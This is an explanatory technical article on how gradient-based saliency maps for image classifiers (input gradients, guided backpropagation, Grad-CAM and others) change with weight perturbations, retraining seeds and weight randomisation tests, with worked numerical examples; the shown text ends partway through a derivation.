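# How Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Change with Network Weights and Random Seeds

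## What is a saliency map, and what can make it change?

A saliency map is an array of scores for how much each part of an input matters to a neural network's output. For an image, the most common input, the map has one score per pixel or small region and appears as a coloured overlay. Engineers and doctors use these maps to check what an image classifier relies on before they trust it, for instance whether a network that classifies chest X-rays responds to the lung or to a label in the corner of the film. Researchers also use them to learn about the data, such as which features of a tissue sample are associated with a good prognosis.

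Many methods for computing saliency maps use gradients, the derivatives also used to train neural networks. These maps can change after a slight change to the network's weights, or after training the same network again from a different random start.

Saliency maps have many names. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists sensitivity map, pixel attribution map, feature relevance and several others, and some papers use "heatmap" or "attention map". The last term can be confused with the "attention weights" in transformers, a type of network. A transformer computes these weights as part of its own calculation, and they determine how much each part of the input draws on every other part. In papers on Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, "attention map" means a saliency map, not a map of these weights.

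### Classifiers, weights and feature maps

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute one score for each class it can recognise, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Convolutional neural networks do this in layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical network whose first layer slides 96 small filters, each 7 pixels square, over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. At every position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its own numbers and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map, which has high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Later layers apply more filters to the previous layer's feature maps. In this network, the second layer responded to corners and edges, and the fourth responded to things like dog faces.

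The network's weights are the numbers in its filters and last few layers. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows each convolution, keeping positive values and replacing negative ones with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Without a step like this, the stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Gradients can jump because the ReLU switches each unit on or off, depending on the image and the weights.

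The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training begins with random weights. The training program compares the network's probabilities on a small batch of labelled images with the correct labels, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It finds that direction by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output towards the input. A saliency map is the result of continuing the same calculation to the pixels while holding the weights fixed.

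### Maps from gradients

The simplest such map is the input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to a classifier with 1000 classes. Write $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$. Then

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

with one derivative for each pixel and colour channel. A large derivative means that a tiny change to that pixel would move the class score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues justified the map by a Taylor expansion: very close to a given image the network behaves almost like a linear function $w^\top x + b$, and the gradient is its weight vector $w$. To get one number per pixel they took the largest absolute value over the colour channels.

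The choice of the logit over the probability matters. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, work out the gradient of the softmax probability $p_c$ as

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j\Big)$$

which shrinks to zero as $p_c$ approaches zero or one. A map of the probability would therefore be nearly blank for exactly those predictions in which the network is most confident.

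Input gradients look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. A linear classifier has the same gradient $w$ for every image, so the gradient hardly explains the output for any particular one. Several variants also use the image itself. Gradient times input multiplies the two pixel by pixel. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank baseline image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT passes the difference in output between the image and a reference image back through the layers, with its own rule for dividing it up at each step.

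Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters one rule of the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU lets the signal from the layer above through only if the unit was on during the forward pass. Guided backpropagation adds the condition that the signal must itself be positive:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;R^{l+1}$$

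Here $f^l$ is the unit's value in the forward pass, $R^{l+1}$ is the signal it receives from above, and $R^l$ is the signal it passes down. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. Four invented units show the difference.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering the ReLU | 2 | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Signal from the layer above | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
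| Ordinary backpropagation passes on | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pictures are much sharper, but they no longer show the derivative of the class score. Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, stops the backward pass early, usually at the last convolutional layer. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer, with $Z$ positions. The method first gives each feature map a weight, its average gradient, and then adds up the weighted feature maps and keeps the positive part:

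$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their values are 4 and 5, the Grad-CAM score is 2 − 1 = 1. Where their values are 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5, so the score is set to zero. In VGG, a widely used network, the Grad-CAM map has only 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Guided Grad-CAM recovers fine detail by enlarging the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map.

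### Maps from perturbations

A perturbation-based method alters parts of the input and measures how the output changes. The oldest one relevant here is occlusion, in which Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A region scores highly if covering it lowers that probability.

LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), first divides the image into super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random subsets of them, runs the classifier on each altered image and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the altered images closest to the original. Each super-pixel's score is its coefficient in the linear model. The division into patches is also a choice, and the number of super-pixels depends on both the image and the segmentation algorithm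 (*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, 2026).

SHAP takes its scores from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give part $i$ of the input its Shapley value,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all parts and $f(S)$ the expected output when only the parts in $S$ are known. This is the average change in output when part $i$ appears, taken over every order in which one could reveal the parts. An image with 100 super-pixels has more than $10^{30}$ subsets, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample, often through Kernel SHAP, a regression like LIME's with weights chosen so that the exact solution would be the Shapley values.

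Optimised masks replace random trials with a search. Fong and Vedaldi look for a mask $m$, with values between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep), that removes as little of the image as possible while pushing the class score down:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda\lVert \mathbf{1}-m\rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

where $\Phi(x;m)$ is the image after blurring, or otherwise deleting, the regions that the mask marks. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) fixes the area of the mask in advance and searches for the mask of that size that maximises the output. Both searches follow gradients, which makes the border between the two families less clean than the names suggest.

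### Sources of change

Woerl and colleagues put most of the possible causes of change in a saliency map into one expression. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights, $D$ the training data and $T$ the training process with all its random choices. The final weights are $\theta = T(\theta_0, D)$, and the saliency map of image $x$ is $S_{f_\theta}(x)$, where $f_\theta$ is the trained network. Even if the image, data, architecture and saliency method stay fixed, the map can change when $\theta_0$ or $T$ changes.

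The map can also change because someone edits $\theta$ after training. An experimenter may overwrite a layer with random numbers or add a little noise to every weight, and an engineer may round the weights to save memory or train the network for a few more steps on new data. In these cases we know what changed and can measure by how much.

Retraining gives no such control, because several parts of training are random. Software draws the initial weights at random, shuffles the training images so that the batches differ from run to run, and augments the images with random crops, flips and similar alterations. Many networks also train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, dropped half the units in two of their layers. A training seed is the number that fixes all these random choices.

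The sources of randomness in training can be separated. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023) used separate seeds for initialisation, data order and augmentation, so that, for example, the same altered images could arrive in a different order. When all three seeds were fixed, repeated runs produced the same network. Some projects have fewer sources. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), a study of molecular data, had a dataset small enough to use whole at each step, so only the initial weights and dropout could vary.

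A fixed seed guarantees the same sequence of pseudo-random numbers, but according to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), it guarantees the same network only if the rest of the environment is also the same. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) lists what can differ: floating-point precision, the scheduling of parallel processes, the automatic choice of low-level operations and the version of frameworks such as PyTorch. *Learning to be Reproducible* (2026) adds compilers. These differences matter because computers round. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor that adds the same numbers in another order can therefore produce a weight that differs in its last digits, and later training steps may enlarge the difference.

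Randomness can also enter after training. Dropout is normally off when a trained network is in use, but some practitioners leave it on to gauge the network's uncertainty. With this practice, known as Monte Carlo dropout, each pass through the network gives a different output and a different map. LIME and sampled SHAP values use random perturbations even when the network is fixed. The explainer seed is the number that controls these draws. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) treats both cases together and measures repeatability by recomputing an explanation of the same input under several seeds and averaging the similarity of the results. Occlusion and the plain input gradient have no explainer seed because nothing in them is random once the user has fixed the settings.

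### Separating the questions

People who ask whether saliency maps are stable can mean quite different things by it.

The weight randomisation test checks whether a saliency map depends on the network's weights at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares the map of a trained network with the map of the same network after its weights are replaced with random ones. The map should change, because one that stays the same is useless for finding faults in what the network has learned.

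One question is whether a saliency map stays similar when small changes to the weights leave the prediction the same. Most users would hope that it does. A separate question is whether the map recurs after retraining. This involves comparing two networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. Their weights can be very different even if the networks are equally accurate. Seed consistency is the similarity of the two networks' maps for the same input.

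The answers to these questions can conflict. An edge detector, which outlines the sharp transitions in a picture, uses no neural network. Treated as a saliency method, it would produce the same map after every small change to the weights and after every retraining, but it would completely fail the weight randomisation test. A high stability score therefore means little until we know that the map depends on the network.

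A map that changes after retraining is not necessarily wrong. A faithful map reflects what its own network computes, so if two networks rely on different parts of an image, faithful maps of the two must differ. Woerl and colleagues distinguish two purposes here. Someone auditing one particular network for unfair decisions needs to see its peculiarities. But when networks are used to find out which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease, the peculiarities that come from the initial weights need to be removed, because those weights have nothing to do with the disease.

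Stability under changes to the input is a separate subject with its own benchmarks. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, for example, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) rotate images by 15 degrees or compress them, keep only those whose predicted class stays the same, and compare the maps before and after. The network is fixed, so the results do not show how a map would respond to new weights. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also warn that a method can be perfectly stable and still give high scores to irrelevant features, a warning that also applies when the weights change.

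### Measuring how alike two maps are

Pearson correlation, the most familiar measure, compares how far each pixel lies above or below the average of its own map, and equals 1 if one map is a brighter or dimmer copy of the other. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the averages. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the scores' ranks, so only the order of the pixels matters. Top-$k$ overlap uses only the $k$ highest-scoring entries of each map, and divides the number of entries in both selections by the number in either.

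These measures can disagree badly. Take two maps of six pixels each:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 5 & 4 \\ 3 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Pearson correlation of 0.92 suggests that the maps are nearly identical, but the Spearman correlation of −0.14 suggests that they are unrelated. Pearson correlation is high because it depends mostly on the one bright pixel that the maps share. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so the five faint pixels matter just as much, and their order is reversed. The top-1 overlap is perfect and the top-2 overlap is one third. Real saliency maps often have a small bright area on a large faint background too, so choosing only one of these numbers to report also determines how much the background counts.

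The measured similarity between maps also depends on whether we keep the signs of the scores. If every score in map $A$ changes sign, the Spearman correlation with the original is −1, but it is 1 if we take absolute values first, as many visualisations do. Adebayo and colleagues reported both versions, and in their tests of integrated gradients the signed correlation fell to zero while the absolute one stayed well above zero. The scale matters too, because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar convert Spearman correlation to a range from 0 to 1, so two unrelated maps score 0.5 on their scale and 0 on the usual one.

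The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality and takes account of where pixels lie. It moves a small window over both maps and computes at each position

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B+c_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+c_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average scores inside the window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ their variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all positions is the result.

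All these measures compare two maps at a time. For a whole collection of networks trained with different seeds, Woerl and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR),

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}$$

where $\mu$ is now the average map over all the networks, $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each pixel across them, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. At an SNR of 1, the part that the maps have in common is exactly as large as the part that varies. If the networks come from independent training runs, the cosine similarity between two of their maps is then roughly $\text{SNR}^2/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$, or one half. An SNR of 0.5 corresponds to a similarity of only 0.2. The ratio does not fall quite to zero even for maps with nothing in common, because the average of $n$ random maps is never exactly blank. For 30 networks the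 floor is about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18.

SNR doesn't show what the variation looks like. Fine speckle that no viewer would notice can produce the same value as a bright patch that moves from the dog to the grass, so Woerl and colleagues also computed SSIM and looked at the maps themselves.

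## Why can a small weight change alter the map but not the prediction?

A prediction depends on the class score, while a gradient-based map depends on how steeply that score rises or falls as each pixel changes. Two roads can cross at the same altitude even though one is level there and the other is climbing. Similarly, two networks can give an image the same score but have very different gradients.

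### Changes that cancel in the score

Adebayo and colleagues introduce their randomisation test with a linear function of two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. At $x = (1, 1)$, the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give a score of 4, but the larger entry of the map moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

Swapping 3 and 1 is a large change. But when there are many inputs, random changes to the weights mostly cancel in the score but not in the map. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with value 1 and weight 0.01, so the score is 100. If each weight then randomly rises or falls by 0.005, each entry of the map changes by half its value. The score adds up all the increases and decreases, so it typically changes by only about $0.005 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.5$, or 0.5%.

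For a general network, write $f(x;\theta)$ for the score of one class and let $d$ be a small change to the weights $\theta$. To first order,

$$f(x;\theta+d) - f(x;\theta) \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\cdot d, \qquad \nabla_x f(x;\theta+d) - \nabla_x f(x;\theta) \approx \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\cdot d$$

The change in the score depends on its first derivative with respect to the weights. That derivative can be small even when the map changes a lot, because the change in the map depends on a mixed second derivative of the score, taken once with respect to the weights and once with respect to the pixels.

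Keeping the gradient map unchanged can place many more constraints on $d$ than keeping the scores unchanged. To preserve one score, $d$ has to satisfy one equation, and to preserve the scores of 1000 classes it has to satisfy 1000. Preserving the whole map can take 150,528 equations for a 224 × 224 colour image, one for each input value. A network with millions of weights has a great many directions in which the map changes but the scores do not. The predicted class is even less sensitive than the scores, since it changes only when another class's score becomes the highest.

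A slightly richer model shows where the change in the map comes from. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, study a single unit $f(x) = H(s)$ with $s = w\cdot x$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. Its gradient is $H'(s)\,w$. They ask what happens when the input changes, but we can just as well change the weights by $d$:

$$\Delta f \approx H'(s)\,(d\cdot x), \qquad \Delta\nabla_x f \approx H'(s)\,d + H''(s)\,(d\cdot x)\,w$$

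If $d\cdot x = 0$, the score stays the same, but the map still changes by $H'(s)\,d$. The other term in the map's change depends on $H''$, the curvature of the activation function, so if a unit's slope changes quickly, even a small change in $s$ can change the map a lot.

A first-order formula is quite reliable for scores. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports that a linear approximation of the logits reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the top-ranked token caused by perturbing language models' weights, with worse agreement for larger perturbations. But for the input gradients of a ReLU network, the formula can fail completely even when the weight change is tiny.

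### Units that switch on and off

Take a network with two ReLU units and a bias $b$, a constant that training adjusts along with the other weights:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + 5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+b)$$

At the input (1, 1) with $b = 0.01$, the left-hand unit outputs 2 and the right-hand unit outputs 0.01, so the score is 2.05. Both units are on, so the gradient is $(1, 1) + 5\,(1, -1) = (6, -4)$. Lowering $b$ to −0.01 switches off the right-hand unit, which reduces the score to 2.00 and changes the gradient to (1, 1). The score changes by only about 2%, but one entry of the map reverses sign and the other falls to a sixth of its value. Occlusion scores for the same input would barely change.

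The score cannot jump here, because a ReLU unit outputs almost nothing just before it switches off. Its slope, however, drops from one to zero at once, so the gradient loses everything that passed through the unit. The mixed-derivative formula predicts no change, because the gradient does not depend on $b$ on either side of the switch.

Large networks have many units close to switching on or off. If a layer has a million units whose inputs lie evenly between −1 and 1, lowering all their biases by 0.001 switches off about 500. Each one usually contributes a small part of the gradient, so a real map is more likely to change through many small jumps than through one large reversal. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes ResNet101, a common image classifier, as linear within each of many regions, so its gradient is constant inside a region and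 jumps at the border.

SmoothGrad makes these jumps smaller because it estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both inputs of the example, the right-hand unit is on for about 53% of the noisy copies when $b = 0.01$ and about 47% when $b = -0.01$. The average gradient then changes only from roughly (3.64, −1.64) to (3.36, −1.36).

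Much of the research on unstable gradients examines changes to the image with the weights fixed, but some of it also applies to weight changes. In a network whose first layer is fully connected, with weight matrix $W$, adding $\delta$ to the input has the same effect on every unit as adding $W\delta$ to the first layer's biases. So the gradient at a slightly different image equals the gradient that a network with slightly different biases would have at the original image.

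### What training leaves open

Training could in principle rule out such changes, but no term in the usual loss depends on the input gradient.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give two examples of how gradients can change with little or no effect on the loss or the predicted probabilities. The first adds a small, high-frequency ripple to the loss. For a single pixel value $x$, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 10. The second adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same, while the gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla g$.

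The argument about logits doesn't apply to a map of the difference between two logits, because $g$ cancels. It doesn't apply to maps of the loss or the probability either, but these become nearly blank when the network is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that noise from training can then easily dominate what is left.

If only the predicted labels have to match, the gradients are even less constrained. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) start with any two-class classifier and any unrelated bounded function that has a gradient almost everywhere. They add a constant to the function wherever the classifier predicts one class and subtract a constant wherever it predicts the other. The result predicts the same labels as the classifier but has the unrelated function's gradients, except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the border between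 the classes.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows how to change a model's gradient map while keeping its scores, as well as its labels, the same on real data. The method works because real data fill only a small part of the input space. In the paper's example, a bank scores loan applicants by gender, income and taxes paid, with weights (0.9, 0.1, 0). Everyone pays 40% tax, so 0.4 × income − taxes equals zero for every applicant. The bank can therefore add 1000 times this quantity to the score without affecting anyone. The weights, and so the gradient, become (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender now looks irrelevant. The paper also proves a general version for curved data surfaces. If the data have far fewer dimensions than the input space, then for almost any chosen gradient map, there is a classifier that produces that map and gives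 the same output as the original on all the data.

These existence proofs do not show that such networks occur in practice. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that someone can deliberately create one by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 with a penalty that pushed its Grad-CAM maps towards the edge of the image. The manipulation succeeded on 97.3% of 10,000 test images, and accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%.

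Ordinary training can also leave arbitrary input gradients, without any attacker. Suppose the corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every image of a data set. The derivative of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of the pixel it acts on, so the weights on the corner pixel never receive an update. They keep their random starting values, and the input gradient at the corner is a weighted sum of those values. Changing these weights would alter the saliency map of every image in the data set without changing any image's score.

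Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that the same thing happens for any direction in which the data do not vary. If the input has $D$ dimensions and the data leave $\ell$ of them unused, then with high probability the part of the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{D}}$$

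where $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are on. This does not shrink as images get larger, provided that the two fractions stay the same. By comparison, two images typically lie about $\sqrt{D}$ apart, so an average gradient of about $1/\sqrt{D}$ is enough to separate them. The leftover from initialisation can thus be much larger than the part that does the classifying. Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, add that the leftovers of two networks with different random starts are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$.

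The theorems cover two-layer networks in which only one layer is trained, and data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Real images do so only approximately. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures with 3072 values each, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, and training can still adjust the weights along the directions that hold the remaining 5%. Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace. The mechanism is real, but how much of the speckle in a deep network's map it explains remains open.

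Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, comes close to training on the gradients as well. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the usual form of adversarial training acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient, which pushes many entries towards zero. This makes the maps cleaner, but not necessarily steadier. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training raised a sparsity index from 0.54 to 0.74 but worsened a measure of how much the map changes relative to the logits, from 11.03 to 13.12. Blurring an early layer's feature maps during training brought this measure back to 11.77. They altered the images and not the weights, but the result is a warning that a small gradient can still change erratically.

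### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation has the same problem with switching units and adds a blind spot of its own. Extend the example with a third unit that counts against the class:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + 5\,\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+b) - w\,\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

At (1, 1) the new unit outputs 1, so it lowers the score by $w$. In the backward pass, the unit receives the signal $-w$, which guided backpropagation replaces with zero.

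| $b$ | $w$ | Score | Input gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 2.05 | (6, −4) | (6, −4) |
| −0.01 | 0 | 2.00 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| −0.01 | 0.1 | 1.90 | (0.9, 0.9) | (1, 1) |
| −0.01 | 0.3 | 1.70 | (0.7, 0.7) | (1, 1) |

Raising $w$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the score and the plain gradient, but the guided map stays at (1, 1). Lowering $b$ by 0.02 affects the score less but changes the guided map greatly. The guided map can therefore respond too little to some weight changes and too much to others in the same small network.

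### Grad-CAM

Suppose the last convolutional layer produces two feature maps,

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the network then applies global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average, here 0.5. With class weights (0.51, 0.49), the score is 0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.5. The weights (0.49, 0.51) give 0.5 as well. The derivative of the score at each of the four positions is a quarter of the class weight, so the two Grad-CAM maps are

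$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.255 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.245 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.245 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.255 \end{pmatrix}$$

The peak has moved to the opposite corner, yet the Pearson correlation between the maps is about 0.998. Comparing only the peaks would suggest a complete reversal, even though the maps as a whole are nearly identical. Comparing the whole maps is more accurate here, since no entry has changed by more than 0.01. Unlike in the ReLU example, only the location of the largest entry has jumped.

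Grad-CAM should be steadier than the input gradient, for two reasons. First, it averages the gradient over 14 × 14 positions, which would shrink independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt{196} = 14$, though neighbouring positions see overlapping parts of the image, so the real benefit must be smaller. Second, the backward pass is short. In a ResNet, only global average pooling and one linear layer separate the last feature maps from the score. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) observes that the gradient is then the same at every position. It depends only on the class weights, because no ReLU in between can switch it on or off. The feature maps change continuously with the weights below them, so the Grad-CAM map of such a network cannot jump. VGG's map can jump, because VGG has further ReLU layers above its last convolution.

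Grad-CAM stops working when moved to an earlier layer, although the map would be finer. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that because Grad-CAM averages gradients across positions, it gives every position the same channel weights, whatever the image shows there. If an early feature map responds to dogs and cats alike, the average cannot separate them. They tested whether a map's peak landed on the named object, and at most earlier layers of a ResNet50, Grad-CAM did worse than always pointing at the centre of the picture. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that Grad-CAM in effect explains a smoother substitute for the network, and so loses some faithfulness to the real one, even at the last layer.

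### Depth, width and nonlinearity

An input gradient passes through every layer and can change at each one. It is a sum over the paths from a pixel to the score along which every unit is on. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) used this sum in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* to compare an untrained network's gradients at two inputs. They assume that each input turns on half the units in a layer and that a quarter are on for both. Half of the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so the share of common paths halves with each layer. The correlation between the gradients is $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers, or about 0.001 after ten.

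ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These make the correlation fall more slowly, as $(3/4)^L$, which is about 0.06 after ten layers. With batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, it falls even more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$.

Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, and two unrelated inputs differ far more than two nearly equal sets of weights. But we can still count paths the same way for a small weight change. If 99% of the active units in each layer stay on, about 90% of the active paths stay active through ten layers and about 61% through fifty. The score changes much less, because the units that switched off had contributed almost nothing to it.

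Width has the opposite effect. A wide layer has many parallel paths, and if their fluctuations are independent, the signal grows in proportion to the number of channels, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Woerl and colleagues measured a pattern consistent with this when they varied the width of small networks.

Nonlinearity can make saliency maps vary in two ways. First, ReLUs can switch paths through the network on or off, which cannot happen in a network without nonlinear steps. Second, nonlinear networks have many separate solutions with similar accuracy, and training can reach different ones from different starting points. A single linear layer with softmax has a convex, bowl-shaped loss, so its training runs head for the same predictions. The second effect probably explains why maps from differently initialised networks still varied about as much as before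 when Woerl and colleagues replaced the ReLUs of a VGG19 with softplus, a smooth function of nearly the same shape. A smooth activation function prevents a tiny weight change from causing a sudden jump in the map, but the weights of separately trained networks differ by much more than that.

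## Does the map depend on the trained weights at all?

In the weight randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers and compared the saliency maps from before and after. Guided backpropagation did badly in the original experiments because its maps changed too little. Later studies had less clear results, and critics have questioned how much the test can show.

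### How the test works

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts with the layer that produces the logits and works down one layer at a time until every layer is random. Layer-by-layer randomisation changes a single layer and keeps the trained weights in all the others, to show which layers the map depends on. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

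The main experiments used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and the cascade randomised this network in 17 steps. Other experiments used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on Fashion-MNIST. The experimenters compared maps using Spearman correlation with and without signs, SSIM, and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each block of 16 × 16 pixels. When they compared input gradient maps of 50 images with pure noise, all four measures averaged less than 0.002 in absolute value, so a clearly positive score means that two maps have something in common.

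The input gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed on any network or dataset, whichever layer's weights were randomized. For example, when an Inception v4 network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with completely random weights. Guided Grad-CAM has the same problem because it takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation.

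The result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure. It would have failed on SSIM alone, since it scored about as high on ImageNet as the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are so smooth that they barely vary within the 5-pixel window used for SSIM, and the small constants in the formula then push the score towards one, which probably explains the high score.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients are harder to judge. After the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, both maps still showed the outline of a bird, although the signs of the scores were no longer related to those in the original maps. The outline comes from the image, which both methods multiply by a gradient term. On MNIST the background is zero, so the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, even if the gradient is pure noise.

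In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about what a digit looks like and does no better than guessing on new images. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map also changed somewhat, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

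### Why clipping brings back the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain how a network with random weights can produce such a recognisable picture. They start with one convolutional layer of $N$ random filters $w_i$, followed by a ReLU and random output weights $V_i$. For a small image patch $y$, the signal that returns to the patch is

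$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_i)\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]\;w_i$$

where $h(V)=V$ for the input gradient and $h(V)=\max(V,0)$ for guided backpropagation. A filter contributes only if it was on, which means that it points at least partly in the same direction as the patch. If the weights have standard deviation $c$, the average of these contributions is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\;w\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

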